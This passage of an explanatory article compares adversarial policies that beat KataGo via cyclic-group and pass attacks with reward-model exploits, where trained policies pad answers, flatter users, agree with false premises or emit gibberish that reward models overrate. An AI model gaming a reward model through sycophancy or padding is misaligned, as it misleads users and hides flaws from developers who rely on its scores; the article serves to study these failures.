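# Strange-looking exploits of Go programs and ordinary-looking exploits of reward models

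## What is being compared?

In machine learning, an exploit is behaviour that wins or scores highly because of an error in the system that opposes or judges it. Researchers have found exploits of programs that play the board game Go. These programs are stronger than any human professional, yet they lose to certain opponents whose moves look absurd and who would lose to an amateur. Researchers have also found exploits of reward models, which are neural networks that learn to score answers from people's choices between them. Developers use these scores to train language models. Most answers known to exploit reward models look normal, but are longer, more flattering, more heavily formatted or more confident than they should be. Gibberish can also earn a high score if someone trains a model to search for it.

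### One game and one answer

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a network to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. An expert player on the team annotated one of the network's wins, in which KataGo played Black. White opened so badly that KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. White then spent more than a hundred moves slowly surrounding a large group of black stones that formed a closed loop. Until White's move 189, KataGo could have saved the group with moves that even someone who had played for a few months might have found. It played elsewhere and lost the group and the game.

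The text case comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that brown sugar is healthier than white sugar, and wrote prompts in which a user states the belief and asks for a comment. Each prompt had two answers, one that only corrected the user and one that agreed and argued persuasively for the belief. To make the agreeing answer as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a preference model (another name for a reward model) scored highest. The preference model that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2 then scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time, probably in part because the correction was so brief. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually beat the agreeing answer, which still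 scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

In each case, the error is made by a fixed system, called the victim. The victim is KataGo in the Go case and the preference model in the text case. A system trained to exploit the victim is called an adversary.

### The rules of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. Stones of the same colour that are next to each other along the lines, not diagonally, form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills an opposing group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. Because a group is captured as a whole, one capture can overturn a game that looked settled.

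A group that encloses two separate empty points is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. Players call a group dead when its owner can no longer save it, even if its stones are still on the board. A cyclic group is a connected group that forms a closed ring around other stones. If the opponent surrounds it and it runs out of liberties, it is removed from the board like any other group.

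A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then counts the points it occupies plus the empty points that it alone surrounds, and White gets a few extra points for moving second. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Programs need a rule that a computer can apply, and the one Wang and colleagues used removes only stones that an algorithm can prove dead. A hopeless stone can therefore stay on the board and prevent the opponent from counting the empty points around it, because an empty region that touches both colours belongs to nobody. Under this rule, a player who is winning can lose by passing too early, and one of the two attacks on KataGo depends on this.

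### How a Go program learns

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). A neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a single number that estimates how the game will end. The parts that produce these outputs are called the policy network and the value network, respectively, though in practice they are branches of one network.

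A tree search uses both. It starts from the current position and adds possible continuations one position at a time. To decide where to look next, it walks down the tree, and at each position $x$ where it is the program's own turn it follows the move $c$ with the largest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\, p(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{N(x)-1}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value estimate over the positions explored beyond $c$, $p(c)$ is the policy network's probability for $c$, $N$ is the number of positions the search has already added from that point on, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the policy network rates as probable and the search has hardly tried. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so it assumes a good reply. When the budget runs out, the program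 tends to play the move it explored most. The number of positions it examines before each move is called its visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players.

The program learns by playing both sides. At the end of each game the rules give the true result $z$: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training then reduces

$$(z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log \mathbf p$$

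plus a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing. The first part pulls the value estimate $v$ towards what actually happened. The second pulls the move probabilities $\mathbf p$ towards $\boldsymbol\pi$, the distribution of moves that the search arrived at. A better network makes for a better search, and the better search supplies better targets for the network. In the original system that Wu described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), KataGo learned from nothing but such games.

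The training data contains only positions that two copies of the same program reached by playing each other, so the network receives almost no correction on positions that neither copy plays into. Search cannot be relied on to fix the resulting errors, because it takes its value estimates from the same network. It corrects a wrong estimate only if it looks far enough ahead to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly, or the end of the game.

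### How a reward model learns, and what learns from it

No rule computes $z$ for an essay or a piece of advice. Developers instead show people, or another AI system, two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to reproduce the choices. The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with choices, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues set out in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025):

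$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the judge picks $y_1$ over $y_2$. Equal scores give each answer an even chance, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives it about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so no particular score marks an answer as good. The data include which answer won but not the reason, so a feature that often accompanies winning answers can raise the score whether or not it made them better.

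A reward-model bias is a systematic preference for such a feature beyond what the quality of the answer warrants. Bharadwaj and colleagues give pairs of answers to a question about the benefits of exercise, where one answer states the benefits and the other opens by congratulating the user on the question. If the congratulation alone earns a higher score, that is a bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which reward models scored an otherwise identical answer higher when it claimed more certainty. The definition mentions quality because a preference for such a feature can be justified, as when an answer agrees with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human preference data and found that the preference for answers that validate the user was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

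Once the reward model is ready, developers freeze it and train the policy, the model that writes the text. (In Go the word covers whatever chooses the moves.) The policy writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model scores them. In the version that Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, describe, training makes answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less so. Left to itself this process can carry the policy a long way from ordinary language, so developers usually add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The policy $\pi$ then maximises

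$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where both averages run over the policy's own answers, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy (the language model as it was before reward training), and $\beta$ sets the price of departure. An answer that has become a thousand times more probable than it was under the reference policy costs about $6.9\beta$. An error in the reward model passes straight into the first term. If the human comparisons rewarded agreement, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues, the reward model can pick up the rule that agreement is good, and a policy trained on its score can come to agree with false premises more often than before.

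### Manifold, distribution and shared error

Two terms, the manifold and the data distribution, describe where an exploit lies among all the inputs that a victim could receive. If every possible input is a point in a very large room, nearly all of the room is junk. For example, language models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ different strings of a hundred tokens, almost none of which is a sentence in any language. Natural data lie on a thin, crumpled sheet of paper somewhere in the room, called the manifold. (In mathematics a manifold can be a curved surface inside a space of more dimensions; for text and Go boards, which change in whole steps, the word is a loose metaphor.) The data distribution is like pencil shading on the sheet, darker where the training data are denser.

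An off-manifold input lies outside the set of natural inputs. An on-distribution input is of a kind that occurs with ordinary frequency in the victim's training data. An input can also be natural but rare in that data. Wang and colleagues call cyclic groups normally very rare, and Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, add that they seldom occur in human games. Rarity alone does not settle whether a position with a cyclic group is off-manifold or natural but rare. It also matters whose games are counted, since KataGo learned from its own games and not from human ones.

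An input does not fool a victim just by being far from the sheet. Zhang and colleagues gave a leading reward model strings of 2,048 random tokens, which scored −3.42 on average, compared with +17.48 for reference answers by the language model GPT-5. An exploit needs an input that the victim mistakenly scores too highly, and a person or program has to find it. When Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to search for such inputs, it produced gibberish that the same reward model nearly always scored above the GPT-5 answer.

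How strange or ordinary an input looks also doesn't tell us whether a human judge would make the same error as the machine. Humans did not share KataGo's misjudgement of the ring, since a player of any strength could see the danger. Flattery is a less clear case. Sharma and colleagues asked crowd-workers without internet access to choose between answers that agreed with a misconception and corrections that came with an explanation. The workers mostly chose the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Errors on ordinary-looking text are not always shared either. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement about as often as people did, but favoured jargon and vagueness much more than people did.

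### What the two cases have in common, and what they do not

Both cases set an optimiser, a process that repeatedly adjusts behaviour to raise a number, against a learned judge that stays fixed. Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained their adversary on games against it. Developers freeze a reward model and train a policy on its scores. KataGo is also a player, but it chooses moves by judging positions, so misjudging a position leads it to play badly. Gleave and colleagues draw the same parallel and warn that a system in training can earn a higher rating by exploiting a flawed judge than by doing its task. The Go researchers were looking for errors, whereas a developer who trains a policy wants good answers and gets exploits as a by-product.

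A bigger difference is that a game of Go has a true result. The adversary's reward comes from the final count on the board, not from KataGo's evaluation of the position, so a wrong evaluation ends in a loss that anyone can see. Open-ended text has no final count. The training process receives only the reward model's score, so a high score for a flattering answer stands until someone outside the process objects. Some language tasks do have results that can be checked. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a rule-based check can supply the reward in mathematical reasoning, while a learned reward model is used for tasks such as creative writing, where no objective rule exists.

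Either kind of exploit might be "hard to notice" in three senses. First, it may be hard to find before anyone has used it. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before their adversary did. Second, it may be hard to recognise in a single example. A competent player can watch the trap close around the ring, but Zhang and colleagues think a longer and more flattering answer may seem more helpful even to a careful reader. Third, it may be hard to detect from the victim's output. KataGo's estimate of its chances typically stayed above 99% for most of a game that it went on to lose, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. A reward model outputs only a single number, which is high when an exploit works.

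## How does the cyclic-group attack beat Go programs stronger than any human?

KataGo cannot play perfectly, because Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions and no computer can work out the best move in all of them. But its weaknesses should be hard to find, because if one copy of the program happens to exploit a weakness during self-play, the other copy loses, and training tends to correct the error. Wang and colleagues therefore searched for weaknesses with a second learning system, which trained only on games against KataGo.

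### Training an opponent for one program

The adversary could affect the game only by placing stones or passing, like any player. It could also give KataGo's neural network any position and see the output, but it could not see the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has this access. KataGo stayed fixed during these games. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

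The researchers started the adversary's network from random weights. A copy of KataGo's network would have been a far stronger start, but they had ruled out access to KataGo's weights and wanted the adversary to explore odd strategies instead of becoming a slightly better KataGo. The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network, so each evaluation took about a fiftieth of the computation.

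The most important change was to the search. KataGo searches as if its opponent will find good replies, so it gives a low value to any trap that a good player would see through. The adversary's search instead samples KataGo's replies from the probabilities in KataGo's own policy network, so it estimates how well a move works against KataGo, including KataGo's mistakes. On its own turns, the adversary chooses moves with much the same formula as KataGo. If KataGo's network gives a 95% probability to ignoring a certain threat, about 19 of every 20 search paths through that position continue with the threat ignored, which raises the estimated value of making the threat.

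This method predicts KataGo's moves as if KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's full search for each simulated KataGo move. That multiplies the compute required by the number of visits KataGo uses, so they trained with the first method.

The adversary starts as a network with random weights, which loses to KataGo almost every time and so has few wins to learn from. KataGo's training method helps because it also teaches the network to predict details such as who will own each point at the end, which it can learn from lost games too. The researchers also used a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers had published its earlier versions, so the adversary could start against a weak one and move up whenever it won more than half its games. Once the adversary could beat the strongest version playing without search, the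 researchers kept that version as the opponent and increased the amount of search it used.

### The pass attack and the patch

Training the first adversary took the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 graphics processor running for 20.4 days, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary still won 99.9% of its games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. Wang and colleagues estimated that this network plays at the level of a weak professional without search.

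The adversary claims one corner and leaves scattered stones elsewhere on the board that it could never save. KataGo appears to be far ahead and passes. The adversary passes too, which ends the game. The adversary scores its corner, but KataGo can't score the empty points around the adversary's leftover stones. KataGo passed in 247 of 250 sampled games and lost all 247. After its last move, it predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, when one more pass would make it lose by 86.

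To a human player this looks like a technicality, since people would have removed the dead stones before counting. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it was set to use and had often trained under, with its options for more human-like passing switched off. The error is therefore real, but it takes little search to prevent. With just 8 visits, KataGo cut the adversary's win rate to about 15%, and with 32 it was safe. Wang wrote in an online discussion that the team was already working on attacks that would win without "weird rule technicalities".

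The researchers patched KataGo by hand so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside territory that an algorithm could prove safe. The patched program was about as strong as before, winning 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when both used 2,048 visits. The first adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program. But the patch created a new weakness in seki, local standoffs in which whichever side moves first loses its stones. The right choice there is to pass, but the patched KataGo had to move, and a separate adversary learned to set up such standoffs. The researchers therefore also tested their next attack on the unpatched program, to make sure that its wins did not depend on a flaw in the patch.

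They then repeated the procedure against the patched KataGo, with a longer curriculum that ended at 131,072 visits. An expert player on the team studied sample games from different stages of training and at first found no consistent strategy in the wins. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was luring KataGo into building large groups with few liberties and capturing them by surprise, but this almost never worked against KataGo at 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, most of its targets were cyclic groups. It didn't begin to win regularly against KataGo with search until close to 500 million steps.

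The finished adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU days to train, about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Most of the adversary's computation went into running KataGo's searches during its training games. The adversary played about a million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

### From bait to capture

The researchers published their game records on a website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, including the full record of the game described at the start of the previous section. In that game, the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits and the adversary played White with 600.

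At move 20, White starts to build a small group as bait in one quarter of the board, in a shape that players would normally consider dead. Elsewhere White plays close to the edges and leaves the centre to Black. The team's expert suspects that this helps later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it can apparently ignore White's moves there safely.

At move 74, White starts using its "dead" stones to help surround Black. Black's stones around them now form an isolated group that loops back and connects to itself. White then closes a second, outer ring around this loop, and the group is lost with move 189. Play continues for another 109 moves, and White wins by 83.5 points.

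KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% until just before the capture, but in some games it swings back and forth. In another game on the website, with KataGo at 4,096 visits, the estimate is 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250 and above 99% at move 254. It falls below 1% again at move 266, returns to 99% at move 268 and drops below 1% at move 272, one move before KataGo loses the group. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less confident.

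### Why more search helps but does not solve the problem

The table gives the adversary's results with 600 visits per move.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

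The last two figures are rough. With 50 games, a result of 72% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%. Even so, KataGo at ten million visits lost more games than it won. A search of that size takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary wins less often as KataGo searches more, which could have several causes. Search might help KataGo judge rings, or it might lead KataGo to build fewer of them. It also makes KataGo's moves match the adversary's predictions less closely, because those predictions assume no search. To test whether search improves KataGo's judgement, the team's expert took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. The researchers then gave KataGo more visits in those positions. It preferred a winning move in two of the ten at 5,000 visits and in eight at 500,000,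 so search does improve its judgement.

The adversary partly made up for this by setting deeper traps. The expert counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the earliest possible capture. The average was 6.4 moves in 25 wins by an earlier version of the adversary against KataGo at 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves in 25 wins by the finished version against KataGo at ten million visits.

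Two extra moves matter because search can correct the value network's error only by following a line of play to the capture or very near it. The number of possible lines multiplies with every move, and the search probably gives few visits to the dangerous ones, since a network that doesn't detect the danger is unlikely to rate White's surrounding moves highly. Wang and colleagues ran KataGo with a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

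### Why a weak player can beat a strong one

The adversary plays ordinary Go badly. A Go novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 points as White. It also played the public on an online Go server for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary, so a single measure of playing strength cannot account for all three results. Elo ratings are such a measure, and they convert the gap between two players' ratings into an expected win rate. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo rates around 4,500 with 512 visits, more than 600 points above the best human, and it is stronger with 4,096. On that scale, the adversary would rate above 5,100 and should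 almost never lose to a human.

The researchers use this circular pattern, called non-transitivity, to test for an exploit. A program that simply played better than KataGo would beat both KataGo and the amateurs. An adversary that beats KataGo but loses to novices must be relying on something specific to KataGo. Extra search should also help a strong player, but the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits, and more visits did not help and may have hurt.

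The same pattern appears among KataGo's earlier versions. The finished attack worked poorly against a very early, much weaker version. In games from partway through the adversary's training, the expert saw this version make many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. It did not seem to detect the traps any better than the final program.

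That kind of luck also seems to explain some of the stronger program's wins. The expert examined ten games in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, beat the adversary. In every game, the adversary formed a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them, the adversary missed a chance to capture. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but mostly with moves that would also make sense as routine ways to finish a won game.

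### The same weakness in other programs

The researchers also tried the adversary, without retraining it, against two other superhuman open-source programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that it won 5 of 142 games (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000 visits per move. An earlier ELF network with the same number of visits had consistently beaten several of the world's top 30 players. A novice should win no games against either program, and Wang says that the adversary won its games with the cyclic attack.

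Like KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF badly misjudge cyclic groups, even though the adversary's win rates against them were low. The adversary was still predicting its opponent's moves with KataGo's network, so the two programs kept playing moves it had not planned for. Wu, who created KataGo, found the misjudgement by feeding test positions to both programs by hand. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu dates this testing to around 2020 or 2021, before anyone knew that an opponent could reliably force the error. After the attack came out, a strong amateur on the team learned it from the game records and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero by hand.

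### Counting liberties along a chain and around a ring

Wu has proposed an explanation based on how these networks carry information across the board. They are convolutional networks, and in most layers each point receives information only from itself and the eight points around it, so information from further away travels one point per layer. The liberties of a large group are scattered along its whole length, so the network has to add them up over a distance. Wu suggests that it learns to do this by passing running totals from stone to stone. For example, if a stone receives a count of three liberties from its eastern neighbour and itself touches one empty point, it passes a count of four to its western neighbour.

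To see when this works, take a line of 19 black stones that bends round until its two ends are separated only by a single white stone. Number the black stones from 1 to 19, and let $\ell_i$ be the number of empty points that stone $i$ touches. Suppose that stones 4, 10 and 16 touch one empty point each, all different, and the others touch none, so the group has three liberties. Let $a_i$ be the total that reaches stone $i$ from the lower-numbered side and $b_i$ the total from the other side. All totals start at zero, and in each layer every stone passes on

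$$a_{i+1} \leftarrow \ell_i + a_i, \qquad b_{i-1} \leftarrow \ell_i + b_i$$

and the stone's own count is $a_i + \ell_i + b_i$. Nothing arrives from beyond the ends, so $a_1$ and $b_{19}$ stay at zero. Once the totals have travelled the length of the line, stone 10 counts one liberty from each side plus its own, which makes three. Stone 1 receives all three from one side and none from the other. Every stone has the right answer, and more layers do not change it.

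If a black stone that touches no empty points replaces the white stone between the ends, the group becomes a ring of 20 stones. It still has three liberties, but it no longer has ends where the totals start from zero. After 19 layers, stone 1 has received all three liberties from one direction and the same three from the other, so its total is six. The totals keep moving around the ring, and after 20 more layers stone 1 has a total of twelve. The strongest KataGo network at the time had 40 blocks of layers, which is more than enough for this. A group with twelve liberties looks safe, and KataGo treats its rings as safe, even though a group with three needs attention at once.

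A network could avoid the error by tracking where each liberty came from, but that is harder to learn and uses more of its capacity. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training does very little to favor the better method. Networks handle small rings correctly because every single-point eye has one, which makes them common in the training data, and because a few layers are enough to take in the whole shape.

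Wu's best evidence comes from editing positions. KataGo's network predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, so he can see which groups it evaluates as alive. Across many positions, the large error appears when an edit closes a ring and disappears when an edit breaks it, even if the stones inside remain surrounded. One sceptic objected that miscounting could not fully explain the error, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supports his view, since KataGo solves those problems only when there is no large ring.

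The hypothesis is also hard to take literally because KataGo's network already receives some liberty counts from an ordinary algorithm, and these did not prevent the error with rings. KataGo's designers added the counts because earlier Go programs sometimes overlooked captures of very large groups. The faulty total may be less exact than a number of liberties, such as a general estimate of how safe a group is. Wu calls his explanation unproven and says he is more than 70% confident that the main idea is right.

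Wang and colleagues looked inside the network for signs of the error. They prepared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, with a complete ring in only one position of each pair. The difference did not affect the best moves or the fate of any group, and it changed the score by at most one point. In the two pairs where the ring was doomed, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

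They then compared activations, the numbers each layer computes on the way to the final output. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (separate maps of the board within a layer) differed across the whole board. Earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. The difference was fainter when the ring was safe. As a control, they moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and these channels showed nothing unusual.

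This confirms that the network processes a closed ring differently from a nearly identical broken one, but it does not show that the channels hold a count or that anything in them goes round the ring twice. Wang and colleagues add that the error may start before layer 26. When they compared KataGo with later versions trained on ring positions, large differences had already appeared by about layer 21.

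The weakness may not depend on convolution alone. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a program using a vision transformer, a type of network whose layers can connect distant points directly, is still vulnerable to attack. Wu had said he did not know whether a transformer would do better. The other half of his explanation, that training games contain too few large rings to teach a better method, could apply to any kind of network.

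## How do reward models come to favour long, flattering, well-formatted and confident text?

KataGo misjudges large rings partly because its training games contain so few of them. Preference data, by contrast, contains plenty of evidence about length, agreement, formatting and confidence, because almost any two answers to a question differ in at least one of them. A reward model's errors about these features come from what it learns from that evidence.

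The following example is invented, and no reward model has scored it. A user writes that they keep spare batteries in the fridge because the cold makes them last longer, and asks if that is right. One answer reads:

Not really. Alkaline batteries lose only two or three percent of their charge a year at room temperature, and damp in a fridge can damage them. A dry drawer is fine.

Another reads:

> Good thinking, and plenty of people do the same. Cold slows the chemical reactions that drain a battery. To get the most from yours:
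>
> - Seal them in an airtight container.
> - Let them warm up before you use them.
> - Keep them away from loose metal objects.
>
> Stored this way, your batteries will last longer.

Each sentence in the second answer is ordinary and roughly true. But together they endorse a habit that is hardly worth the trouble, and they leave out the fact that would have let the user see this. The second answer is also longer, approves of the user, contains a list and ends without a hedge. If a reward model scored it higher, researchers could not tell from the score which of these four features had raised it. To find out, they need pairs of answers that differ in only one feature.

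### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues made such pairs with the language model GPT-4o. To test length, they had GPT-4o answer a question, then told it to make the answer longer and change nothing else. Rewriting always alters the wording a little, so comparing the long version with the original would mix the effect of length with the effect of rewriting. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o shorten the long version again and compared the two rewrites. They did the same for list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness, with 100 questions for each.

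The questions for length, formatting and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from different language models. For agreement, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset scored the pairs. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

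The researchers counted how often the reward models preferred the edited answer and how often people did. They also counted how often the two disagreed about the same pair:

$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the reward model preferred the edited answer in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $h_i$ is defined the same way for the human majority.

The reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, and people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models preferred the answer with a list in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it at about the same rate. Averaged over the five features, reward models and human majorities disagreed on 39.4% of pairs.

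People preferred the more agreeable answer about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, but they disagreed on 40.6% of these pairs. Two judges choosing by coin toss would disagree on about 50%.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise in the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement among the raters, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. It averaged 71.9% on the pairs testing length and 74.1% on those testing agreeing with the user. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%. The majority vote on a single pair is therefore weak evidence about which answer was better, and the overall rates are more informative than the pair-by-pair disagreement.

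### Raters' taste and overlearned cues

A reward model can come to favour a feature in two ways. Raters may like the feature itself, in which case the model has learned their taste correctly. Or the feature may tend to appear alongside something else that raters like, and the model learns to reward the feature instead.

The reward models' preference for lists seems to come from raters' taste, since people favoured the added list as much as the models did. With jargon, the models seem to have overlearned a cue. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from their training data, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. But when GPT-4o added jargon and changed little else, people preferred the result in only 20.9% of pairs. The difference may arise because technical vocabulary in ordinary data tends to come with technical knowledge.

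The training data may not allow a reward model to distinguish length from useful content. Suppose that in every training pair, each additional useful fact takes 20 additional words. A reward model that gives one point per fact and nothing per word then makes the same predictions as one that gives nothing per fact and 0.05 points per word, so training could produce either. Their predictions differ only on answers that add words without adding facts, and a policy that learns to pad its answers will produce many of those.

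The features are less tightly linked in real data, but Bharadwaj and colleagues found signs of the same problem. On the edited pairs, people tended slightly to choose the response with less of a feature (average correlation −0.12), while a strong reward model tended to choose the one with more (+0.36).

### Length

In ordinary comparisons, people tend to choose the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer would match 57.1% of the human choices in Chatbot Arena data. This is consistent with people preferring the shorter answer in the edited pairs, because GPT-4o had instructions to add only length, whereas a naturally longer answer often contains extra content.

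Some correlation between length and reward is legitimate, because an answer that adds a missing step or a necessary warning is both longer and better. *Reward Bias Substitution* surveys studies in which scores rise with length when the extra words carry information, then level off beyond roughly 100 tokens. Two methods of forcing the correlation down more than doubled a reward model's failures on prompts where raters had favoured the longer answer.

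The size of the correlation also depends on how researchers calculate it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four at or near the top of a leading benchmark and one older, on 64 generated answers to each of several hundred prompts. Across the five models, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.32 in absolute value when all the answers were pooled, and 0.10 when it was calculated separately for each prompt. Pooling inflates the figure because some questions get answers that are both long and highly scored. This doesn't help a policy in training, which can only vary its answer to the question it is given.

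Fein and colleagues then tested whether length could outweigh correctness. They had a language model solve school mathematics problems many times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, both averaging under 200 words. They also had the model expand each correct solution to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

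| Reward model | Correct solution at normal length | Correct solution, expanded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, on DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, on Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, on Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork, on Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Allen Institute, on Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The older reward model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones at normal length, but it usually picked the correct solution once that solution was much longer, so it was evidently rewarding length. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was longer. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. Lengthening the solutions could also have introduced mistakes that deserved a lower score. But in three of the four models, most of the drop in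 accuracy disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the model's internal signal that separates long answers from short ones. Length therefore seems to be the main cause.

The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred padding on everyday questions, but newer ones penalise it in mathematics, so it is too simple to say that current reward models prefer long answers.

According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that the answers raters choose in preference data are disproportionately long, and that policies trained on the resulting rewards write longer answers. A slight preference for longer answers can have a large effect because the policy does not reproduce the raters' votes in proportion. If raters choose the longer answer 57% of the time and the reward model turns this into a small bonus for length, the policy can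 collect the bonus on every answer. Only the KL penalty and the other qualities that the reward model scores limit how far the policy favours length.

Answers do not always grow much longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* also reports a training run in which a small language model learned from the Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The language model's average answer grew from 192 tokens to 204, but the researchers had capped answers at 256 tokens during training, which left little room for growth.

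### Agreement with the user

A preference for agreement is hard to measure on matters of opinion, where the user may be right. Fein and colleagues used factual questions with several possible answers, and kept only those on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then added a sentence in which the user suggested an answer. A wrong suggestion was no good reason for the model's ranking of the answers to change.

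All five reward models favoured the user's wrong answer on some questions. The Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B did so least often, at 23.7% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the Allen Institute's model and 63.3% for the older DeBERTa model. When the user's suggestion was right, the Allen Institute's model agreed 99.6% of the time, the best result of the five. Its high rates in both cases suggest that it rewards agreement itself.

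Raters are at least partly responsible. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* suggests two reasons. A rater may find the agreeing answer kinder or more supportive without sharing the belief, or may hold the same misconception as the user. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, so the paper predicts, but does not test, that data from these raters will produce more sycophantic reward models than data from independent raters.

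Models used in place of people to judge answers can favour agreeable answers more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked three general-purpose language models which answer was better in each of their edited pairs. The models preferred the more agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### When training increases agreement

Even a reward model that sometimes favours agreement will not necessarily make a policy more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the condition under which it does. The derivation starts from the training objective in the first section, with its price $\beta$ on departures from the reference policy. If training finds the best possible policy, that policy is

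$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

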